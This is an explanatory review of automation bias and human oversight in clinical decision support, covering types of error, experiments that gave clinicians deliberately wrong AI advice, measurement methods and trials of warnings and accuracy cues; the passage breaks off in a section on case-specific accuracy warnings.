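# Automation bias and human oversight in clinical decision support, and which decisions to reserve for humans

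## What automation bias is and what human oversight is meant to do

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output and to discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians who use clinical decision support, which is software that gives advice about a particular patient. Hospitals that use such software usually keep a person formally in charge of the result. This is a form of human oversight, which means any arrangement in which a person has the job of noticing and correcting the software's errors. How well oversight works depends on whether people notice the errors and have the power to act on them. Both factors also affect which decisions should be reserved, meaning that a person must make them whatever the software advises.

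### What the software does

Some clinical decision support follows written rules. For example, when a doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner, an alert may warn that the combination can cause bleeding. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, class these alerts as simple, old-fashioned AI that patient-record systems already contain. Developers train computer-aided detection on large sets of labelled images, and it marks areas of a mammogram or chest scan that resemble the diseased examples. The newest kind of support is the large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. A doctor types in the symptoms and test results, and the model returns a likely diagnosis with reasons.

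An interaction warning is easy to check because any drug reference will confirm or refute it. A marked patch on an image is harder to check, since the radiologist can examine the patch closely but the marker doesn't help with the rest of the image. An LLM's diagnosis is harder still because it comes with an argument that may read well even if the diagnosis is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, describes it as plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

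### One patient and three errors

Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department treating a patient with chest pain. She takes the history, examines the patient, runs the tests and then, as the department's guideline requires, consults a new AI system. She believes it diagnoses chest pain better than the average cardiologist. The system gives condition A a probability of 76% and condition B 13%, and spreads the remaining 11% over eight rarer conditions. A fits the history reasonably well, so she treats for A. The patient has E, one of the rarer conditions, and the treatment for A is very risky for people with E. Holm and colleagues don't name the diseases, but a heart attack (A) and a tear in the wall of the aorta (E) would fit, because blood-thinning drugs that help with the first can be fatal with the second.

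She has made a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from the software. Clinicians can make the same error with LLMs. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious disease consultation, gives the example of a doctor who follows a model's advice and starts HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection, a fungal disease.

Now suppose the hospital also runs software that marks abnormalities on chest X-rays. The torn aorta shows up as a widened shadow in the middle of the chest, but the software does not mark it. The doctor, who would have studied the film closely a year ago, glances at the unmarked image and moves on. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the software did not flag it. Such errors are hard to catch partly because the doctor has no advice to disagree with. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical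 safety*, a 2019 paper, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal.

In the last version of the case, the system correctly ranks the torn aorta first, but it has raised the same alarm wrongly twice that week, so the doctor dismisses it and treats for a heart attack. This is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring software advice that is right, and it harms the patient in the same way the commission error did. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, counts ten that described over-reliance or related biases. It also reports clinicians who dismissed alerts and clinicians whose trust collapsed after they saw the software err, even though it was performing within expected bounds. A remedy that only makes clinicians more suspicious of software could therefore replace one error with another.

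### Why people defer

One explanation starts from the limited attention that a clinician has to share among tasks. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together two separate lines of research, one on operators who stop watching an automated process closely (automation complacency) and one on people who use automated advice to make decisions (automation bias). They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and they proposed a single attention-based model to explain both complacency and bias. On this account, a nurse with six patients looks where something seems to need attention and so overlooks a monitoring screen that shows no warnings, without ever deciding to trust the software.

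Checking also takes effort. In a 2019 prescribing experiment, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that participants did less to verify the safety of their prescriptions when decision support was switched on. When the support was wrong, participants who verified less made more prescribing errors. This is a correlation, so it may partly reflect careless prescribers who check little and err often. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the drop in checking, which followed from the presence of the software.

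People also come to trust a system with a good track record. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, they are least likely to catch its mistakes when it has generally been reliable, they have several things to do at once, and their shift is ending. This deference is understandable. As Holm and colleagues point out, hospitals will adopt these systems once the systems make fewer errors than clinicians, and a junior doctor who overrules one may feel as if she were overruling a senior colleague on the phone. But she can learn little from the system's average accuracy about whether it is wrong about this patient.

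Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis, and that a person's reliance on mental shortcuts helps to predict it. They also find that the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

Researchers disagree about how much automation bias depends on being busy. The prevailing view in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has been that the bias arises only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found it in single tasks as well. Those tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the automated answer was hard to verify. If they are right, relieving a doctor of other work will not remove the bias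 if the diagnosis is still hard to check.

Lyell and Coiera's evidence is limited. Only six of the 40 studies came from health care, and few reported whether the errors differed significantly from those in a control condition. In a later experiment, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found both commission and omission errors with prescribing alerts, and neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made a difference. The result for interruptions fits the single-task view, but the result for complexity does not fit Lyell and Coiera's suggestion that the mental load of the decision drives the bias. Some of the disagreement may come from studying different work, since Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks concerns complacency in monitoring, while most of Lyell and Coiera's single-task cases involve diagnosis.

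### How large the effect is, and how to measure it

The most widely used estimate comes from a systematic review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, published in 2012 in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the fullest account of the review. The search narrowed 13,821 papers to 74 studies, 30 from health care and 26 from aviation.

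Only four of the 74 studies were alike enough to pool. Each compared clinicians given erroneous computer output with a control group given none. Three tested how clinicians read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), and one tested how nurses checked drug-infusion orders for children. Participants given the erroneous output made the corresponding mistake on 231 of 427 occasions (54%), and the control groups made the same mistake on 172 of 407 (42%). The weighted risk ratio across the studies was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), which means that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter.

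*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, still quotes the figure, but there are reasons to treat it with some caution. It is a relative increase, equal to about 12 percentage points in these data, and does not mean that clinicians follow wrong advice 26% of the time. Two of the four studies could not, on their own, rule out the possibility of no effect. The nursing study compared computer-generated orders with handwritten ones, which is rather different from studying advice about a diagnosis. Four studies were also too few to test whether researchers had left null results unpublished.

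The most obvious way to measure the bias is to count how often people end up agreeing with wrong advice, but the 42% in the control groups shows that some of them would have been wrong anyway. Goddard therefore regards "negative consultations" as the clearest measure. The clinician records an answer before and after seeing the software's advice, and a negative consultation is a case in which a right answer becomes a wrong one.

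Suppose a doctor judges 40 cases in which the software's advice is wrong. Before seeing the advice, she is right in 25 cases and wrong in 15, and in ten of those 15 she makes the same mistake as the software. After seeing it, she switches from the right answer to the software's wrong one in five cases and changes nothing else. She now agrees with the wrong advice in 15 of the 40 cases, or 37.5%. But the advice could mislead her only in the 25 cases she first judged correctly, and it did so in five of them, or 20%.

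Goddard found four studies with before-and-after answers, in which negative consultations made up between 6% and 11% of all cases. Including cases in which the clinician was wrong to start with makes the loss look smaller. In one of the four, by Westbrook, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using the system and 50% afterwards, while 7% of answers went from right to wrong. Clinicians therefore gave up roughly one in four of their right answers, even though the system improved their results overall. None of the four studies had a control group that reconsidered its answers without software, so some of the switches may be ordinary second thoughts. The method is also artificial because it makes clinicians commit to an answer first, whereas an alert or a marked scan often reaches them before they have formed one.

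Across the wider set of studies, automation bias depends heavily on circumstances. Skitka and colleagues found more commission errors than omission errors in two aviation experiments, but another aviation experiment, by Mosier and colleagues, found omission errors in 55% of opportunities and no commission errors. Some studies of computer-aided detection found no automation bias. One explanation was that the software's false alarms didn't look like the things people mistake for disease, so readers could easily dismiss them.

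Goddard also looked for factors that strengthen or weaken the effect. People with less experience of a task tended to over-rely on the software more, though they also gained the most from it. Doctors accepted advice more readily when they were unsure of their own diagnosis, and Goddard judged misplaced trust to be possibly the strongest cause of over-reliance. Systems that were highly but not perfectly reliable made users complacent. Incorrect advice had more influence when the screen displayed it prominently. The evidence on workload and time pressure was less clear. Several studies linked them to heavier reliance, but in one, harder trials improved performance, apparently because people inspected the data more closely. *Stuck on Suggestions* still finds the evidence on time pressure inconclusive.

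It is also uncertain how much the bias has to do with automation. An older experiment in Goddard's review found that people were predisposed to trust an automated aid over a human one. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three later experiments, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which the same kind of numeric prediction came either from an algorithm or from a human expert. Participants were not more likely to follow the algorithm in any of the three, and in the third, whose participants were civil servants, they were less likely to. The answer may affect the choice of remedy, because if any confident adviser has this effect, replacing the software with a senior colleague would not solve the problem.

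### Four jobs for the human

Automation bias is a failing of people who could have corrected the software and did not. Other people see the error but cannot correct it, such as a benefits clerk with no legal power to depart from the figure the computer produces. Training and better screens might help a doctor who trusts the software too much, but they would not give the clerk that power. European data-protection guidance, which Holm and colleagues quote, requires a reviewer to have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and to consider all the relevant data. The evidence on checking suggests that reviewers should also have time to do it. How these requirements apply in practice depends on the reviewer's job.

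The junior doctor with the chest-pain patient is weighing advice. The decision is hers from the outset, and the software's output is one piece of evidence. She needs her own findings, enough time to consider the unlikely 11%, and some idea of how often the system errs with patients like this one, which a headline accuracy figure does not provide. She already has the authority, at least on paper, but a guideline that sends her to the system and a belief that it outperforms cardiologists discourage her from using that authority.

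Sign-off comes later in the process, when the software has prepared a decision or a document, such as a refusal of insurance cover or a discharge letter, that takes effect only if a named person approves it. That person needs to see the records the software used as well as the draft. A doctor who reads only the letter may spot a false statement but is unlikely to notice an omission. The person also needs enough time, which is what they are most likely to lack, because a proper check may take ten minutes and approval takes only a click. They must also be free to refuse without falling behind a quota.

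In an override, a person replaces the software's result with their own decision. The result stands unless somebody steps in, as when software places an emergency patient in a low-urgency queue and a nurse moves the patient up. The nurse needs a reason to check that patient, must do so before the wait causes harm, and must be able to change the queue, not just comment on it. If staff must write a justification to override the software but not to agree with it, they can still override it, but doing so takes extra work each time.

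A patient or claimant starts an appeal after the decision has taken effect. The reviewer needs the reasons for the original decision and any new evidence the person brings. The reviewer can usually take longer than a doctor on shift, but the patient has to wait. The reviewer must also have the authority to set the decision aside. If the software applied a rule correctly but the rule itself did the harm, this must include discretion, the legal authority to decide a case on its circumstances and not only by a fixed rule. An appeal can correct only errors that somebody has noticed. If the software leaves a tumour unmarked and the radiologist passes the scan as clear, the patient does not know there is anything to appeal.

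## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

Hospital records don't include errors that nobody noticed, so they are a poor guide to how often clinicians accept bad advice. Many researchers therefore run experiments with planted errors, which are mistakes they put into the advice on purpose. They collect cases with known answers, either vignettes (written cases used in place of real patients) or stored scans, and attach advice to each, usually with most of it correct. Clinicians work through the cases without being told which advice is wrong, and the researchers compare how often the clinicians reach the correct answer when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

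An experiment needs an unaided condition to separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of sound advice. Suppose a group of doctors gets 80% of cases right with sound advice and 40% with wrong advice. If the same doctors get 60% right on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 20 points and sound advice raised it by 20. Several of the best-known experiments have no unaided condition.

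In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians decided how to support the circulation of patients in complicated sepsis vignettes. The researchers withheld the AI's advice from each physician in one randomly chosen case, and in those cases the physicians chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time. As in the control groups that Goddard pooled, they made many wrong decisions without receiving bad advice.

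### From electrocardiograms to chest X-rays

The method predates the current generation of AI. Researchers used it with computer readings of electrocardiograms, as in most of the studies that Goddard pooled. Goddard, in a thesis, and Lyell and colleagues extended it to prescribing.

In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, then answered again after seeing the output of a fictitious AI. When the output was right, correct diagnoses of everyday cases rose by 13 points. When it was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct management plans by 29, yet the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points, which would give them less reason to ask for a second opinion.

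Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether it matters if advice appears to come from a machine. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician saw eight X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. The researchers randomized which two, so that the difficulty of particular X-rays could not explain the result. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to an AI system for some physicians and to an experienced radiologist for the rest.

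Diagnoses were much more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, by about 40% among the radiologists and 38% among the other physicians. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy, even though radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it. Individuals varied widely. Among the radiologists, 28% got both wrong-advice cases wrong and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would follow wrong advice, so a hospital would struggle to identify in advance which staff most need help.

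### Wrong scores and missing marks on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

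Radiologists at every level of experience were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The table shows their accuracy, with group sizes from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last two columns are calculated from those accuracies and show what overall accuracy would be if 30% or 3% of the advice were wrong.

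| Experience | Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Overall, 30% of advice wrong | Overall, 3% of advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 77.9% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 79.6% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

If 30% of the advice is wrong, the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy would be 0.70 × 79.7 + 0.30 × 19.8, or about 62%. If 3% is wrong, it would be 0.97 × 79.7 + 0.03 × 19.8, or about 78%. The readers are just as easy to mislead in both cases, but they see wrong advice much less often in the second. Experienced readers' advantage also shrinks, from almost ten percentage points to about three.

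At the lower rate of wrong advice, most of the remaining errors would come from rejecting good advice. Out of 1,000 mammograms, 30 would come with a wrong suggestion, and inexperienced readers would score about 24 of those wrongly. The other 970 would come with a correct suggestion, but the readers would still score about 197 of them wrongly, roughly eight times as many.

These figures hold only if readers behave the same way at both error rates, which is doubtful. Readers who saw a wrong suggestion in almost one case in three had reason to doubt the correct ones too. With a more reliable system, they might accept a larger share of both correct and wrong suggestions. Some neighbouring categories lead to similar care, so a wrong category is not the same as a missed cancer.

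Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, which would tend to lead to unnecessary tests. But according to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with how the readers performed without AI. The fall in accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore includes both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice.

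A July 2026 study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, supplies the missing baseline. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The errors were the tool's own, but they were common in the set of 60 cases. The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases and wrongly marked healthy tissue in another 14.

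AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, for cancers the tool missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader catches) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. The readers also looked at these images slightly less closely. These are omission errors by experienced readers, measured against their own unaided work. They all read unaided first, so the order may have affected the results, though a second look at the same cases would more likely help than hurt.

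The tool's false alarms did not cause similar harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the wrongly marked healthy cases with the tool and 21% without it. The tool showed a suspicion score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled the woman. In one healthy case with scores of 35% and 10%, six of the ten readers marked a false finding when they read alone, and two did so with the tool.

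Experienced readers also resisted false marks in a smaller study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) with and without AI marks. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

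These results suggest that experience helps most when the software has marked something the reader can examine and reject. An expert can recognise that a false mark is a normal vessel, but has no prompt to look at a cancer the software left unmarked. The groups are very small, though, and in the mammography experiment even the five very experienced readers got fewer than half of the wrong-advice cases right. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes another recent study, from Milan, in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

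### Physicians with training in AI

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 to test whether physicians who know how LLMs fail read LLM reasoning sceptically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

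Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and could also consult their usual reference sources. The 22 physicians in the control group received the model's suggestions unmodified. For the other 22, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the choice of next steps.

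The control group scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the control group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

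These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong suggestion. They appear to cover all six vignettes, including the three for which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the unadjusted gap between the groups on those was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include people who never saw the errors.

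The control group received good advice rather than none, so part of the gap may be due to help that the other group did not get. Wrong advice still affected physicians who had 20 hours of training, but the training may have reduced the effect, which the trial could not measure because it had no untrained group. The same team later tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

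### Citations that accompany right and wrong answers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes an LLM makes by itself, rather than planted errors, whose form researchers choose. They built a system called CORA, which searches guidelines and a textbook on skin disease and returns an answer with the passages it used. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed the original choice.

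Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. These 23 "negative consultations" were only 3% of all decisions. But in the 48 decisions where the physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, physicians gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35%. By subtraction, the other six new errors came in cases where CORA was right, so some physicians abandoned a right answer without receiving wrong advice.

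Physicians were more likely to change their answer when they thought CORA's citations supported its answer, whether CORA was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) if they thought at least one cited passage supported it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they saw support in the citations, and in 2 of 25 if they saw none.

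Chanda and colleagues do not regard this as blind deference, because physicians who simply obeyed the system would have given up nearly all of those 48 right answers. The physicians were checking, but their checks sometimes failed. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct, and a reader may mistake that match for proof.

The evidence that citations caused the new errors is weaker. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have judged the passages more generously. The numbers are also small, and no group saw the answers without citations. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately.

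### Partial shifts towards the software's estimate

Many clinical judgements are estimates on a scale, so a clinician can move part of the way towards bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They judged 20 images without AI help and, after a two-week break, the same 20 with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working model that made substantial errors on about half of the images.

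The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assisted judgements (7%), the AI was wrong and so was an expert who had been right without it. In 29, the AI's correct estimate moved an expert from wrong to right. Although the harmful changes outnumbered the helpful ones, the experts' estimates were on average closer to the true percentage with the AI than without it. This is possible because a small shift near 25% can change whether an estimate counts as right, while a large improvement elsewhere on the scale does not.

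The study also measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information that one has already seen. A simple model treats the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × software's estimate

A weight of 0 means the person ignores the software, and a weight of 1 means the person adopts its figure. When the researchers fitted a model of this kind, the experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

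Suppose a sample contains 20% tumour cells. A pathologist working alone would estimate this correctly, but the software shows 35%. With w at 0.45, the pathologist instead estimates about 27%, which is above the threshold. The laboratory then sequences a sample with too little tumour DNA and may miss a mutation that would have changed the treatment. The pathologist never accepted the software's figure and might honestly report having corrected it.

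Time pressure raised the weight experts gave the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful changes were no more frequent with the countdown (19 with it and 19 without), but they were larger. In those cases, the experts' estimates were on average 27.8 points from the true value under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. With so few cases, this difference is only suggestive. A countdown also imitates a busy laboratory imperfectly, because the pressure there comes from the number of cases still waiting.

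Averaging two estimates is sensible if they are independent and about equally good, so a weight near one half is not in itself a mistake. People usually move less, only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although not as far. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the changes may also be ordinary variation between two attempts at a difficult visual task.

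### Outcomes that contradict the software

Clinicians in these experiments had little chance to discover that the software was unreliable, because nobody told them how their cases turned out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians that information. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

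In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a drug to patients labelled "highly sensitive" or "low sensitivity". The labels were worthless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. Physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. About 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients went untreated, and the drug would have cured six or seven more of them on average.

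The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. They gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other. Their rating for the second group was almost right, but they had withheld the drug from nearly half of those patients.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients in each group recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the patients the AI labeled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. The labels explain the 20-point gap between the ratings, since nothing else distinguished the groups. They cannot explain all of the error, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway.

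Acting on a wrong label can keep a doctor from collecting the evidence that would show it is wrong. To learn what a drug does, a doctor has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

Deference was also fairly reasonable in this setting. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug except the label and the outcomes, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully separate bias from sensible reliance on a protocol, but argue that the recovery rates should at least have changed the physicians' ratings. They also relied on an online survey platform and on participants'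 own statements that they were doctors.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked physicians how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how strongly the labels affected treatment. Similarly, the radiologists discussed earlier rated AI advice lower but were just as affected by it. A hospital that surveys its staff about trust may therefore learn little about how much they rely on the software.

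### Bad advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that such results show the effect of bad information, whatever its source. A misleading referral letter or a consultant's mistaken opinion would presumably also lower a doctor's score. The trial by Qazi and colleagues cannot rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a person or a textbook. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues cannot either, because every suggestion was presented as coming from an AI.

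The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues is the most direct test, and it largely supports the objection. Physicians received the same advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a radiologist, and wrong advice did similar damage under both labels. An earlier version of the experiments by Vinas's team offers some indirect support, since members of the public made the same mistakes when the researchers did not explicitly attribute the patient labels to an AI.

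The result was not statistically significant, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the label. The published estimates for radiologists are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of a correct diagnosis under the human label to odds about twice as high. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it cannot show how much harm the wrong advice did under either label.

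The experiment also held constant some of the ways software differs from a colleague. Every physician received advice on every case before giving a diagnosis. In ordinary practice, as Gaube and colleagues point out, doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, and they can then question the colleague about the answer. Software can show doctors its answer before they look at the case, every time. If this leads them to look for evidence that confirms the answer, the harm comes from how the hospital uses the software and could occur even if the label has no effect.

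Omission errors are also a problem for the objection that "automation bias" may be an effect of advice in general, not of machines in particular. In the NHS study, the harmful advice was the absence of a mark. A second human reader who passed a scan as normal might have the same effect, but none of these experiments tested that. The objection is strongest for explicit wrong suggestions, where the evidence gives little reason to think that doctors are more easily misled by machines than by people. Even there, it does not make the errors less harmful to patients.

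### The limits of vignettes and planted errors

A vignette contains only the facts its author chose to include. The doctor cannot go back to the bedside, repeat a blood test or wait an hour to see whether the patient improves, any of which might reveal a wrong diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues let physicians use their normal reference sources, but Chanda and colleagues told theirs not to consult anything else. Because of these limits on checking, vignette experiments may exaggerate how often bad advice would reach a patient.

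Other features have the opposite effect. Participants know researchers are studying them, and they usually work without interruptions or a queue of waiting patients. But they may take less care because no one will come to harm. Nobody can tell from the vignettes alone which of these effects is strongest.

Error rates in these experiments are also far higher than a hospital would tolerate from most software. The advice was wrong in 25% of cases in the chest X-ray experiment, in 30% of the later mammograms, and in half of the vignettes for Qazi's treatment group. Researchers set the rates this high because, at an error rate of 1%, they would need thousands of readings to observe a few dozen errors. The results therefore measure how often clinicians follow a wrong suggestion when they see one, but not how often that happens in a hospital, which also depends on how often the software is wrong.

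The result of such an experiment also depends on which patients the software gets wrong. Researchers who assign errors at random will put many of them in cases that doctors find easy, whereas real software may make its errors in cases that are hard for everyone. The CORA results suggest this pattern. Calculated by subtraction from the published counts, CORA's error rate was about 9% when the physician's first answer was right and about 20% when the physician's first answer was wrong. When both are wrong, the software can't lead the physician away from a correct answer, but the physician is also poorly placed to notice the software's mistake.

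For similar reasons, the experiments provide little evidence on whether a hospital would do better without the software. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual measures, such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task, often fail to capture when the software is useful to clinicians. For instance, a doctor might reject a system's diagnosis and still benefit because it prompted another test. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

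People miss a larger share of targets in visual searches as the targets become rarer, notes Jeremy Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), which suggests that clinicians will catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. Cancer is present in perhaps 0.4% of screening mammograms in North America, but it was present in 40 of the 60 cases in the NHS study. Readers who expect almost every scan to be normal may miss even more of the cancers that the software leaves unmarked than the study's readers did. Most of these experiments also lasted only one or two sessions, too short to show whether clinicians who use a system for months learn where it fails or gradually stop looking.

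## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

Physicians in Qazi's first trial still accepted planted errors after 20 hours of training about AI. Researchers have also tried changing what clinicians see, by adding a warning about how reliable the advice is, giving reasons for it, or withholding it until the clinician has formed a view.

A warning can cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose a doctor receives 100 suggestions, ten of them wrong, and makes a mistake whenever she follows a wrong one or rejects a right one. At first she follows five of the wrong suggestions and rejects nine of the 90 right ones, which makes 14 mistakes. A warning leads her to follow only three of the wrong suggestions but to reject 18 of the right ones. She now makes 21 mistakes, even though she is less prone to automation bias.

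### Accuracy cues

Qazi's team tested two on-screen cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in LLMs worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that the model makes mistakes, and a percentage and traffic light for each case.

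Three LLMs produced the traffic light by rating their confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

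Both groups received the same flawed advice, so the cues are the likely cause of the difference. But the score appears to combine cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice, so it could have risen because physicians rejected more of the flawed advice, made better use of the sound advice, or both. The trial also tested the two cues only together.

The traffic light works only if the three models make different mistakes. Suppose each model misses a wrong recommendation 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will miss the same error in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If they always fail together, perhaps because they all learned from the same outdated guideline, the figure is 20%. Averaging doesn't help in that case, because three identical assessments carry no more information than one.

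Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. If two models rate a wrong recommendation at 98% and the third at 50%, the average is 82%. With a benchmark accuracy of 80%, the doctor would see an orange light, as they would for many correct recommendations.

Shared errors are a particular worry here because GPT-5.1, which gave the advice, was also one of the three registered raters, alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the trial, it rated errors that researchers had inserted, which it might not have made itself. In a hospital, it would rate its own mistakes and would presumably be less likely to catch them. The light may therefore work less well on a model's own errors than on inserted ones.

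### Accuracy on similar past cases

A warning could instead be based on the software's accuracy in similar cases. A sepsis alert that is right 80% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time for patients on dialysis, and the screen could show the lower figure for them.

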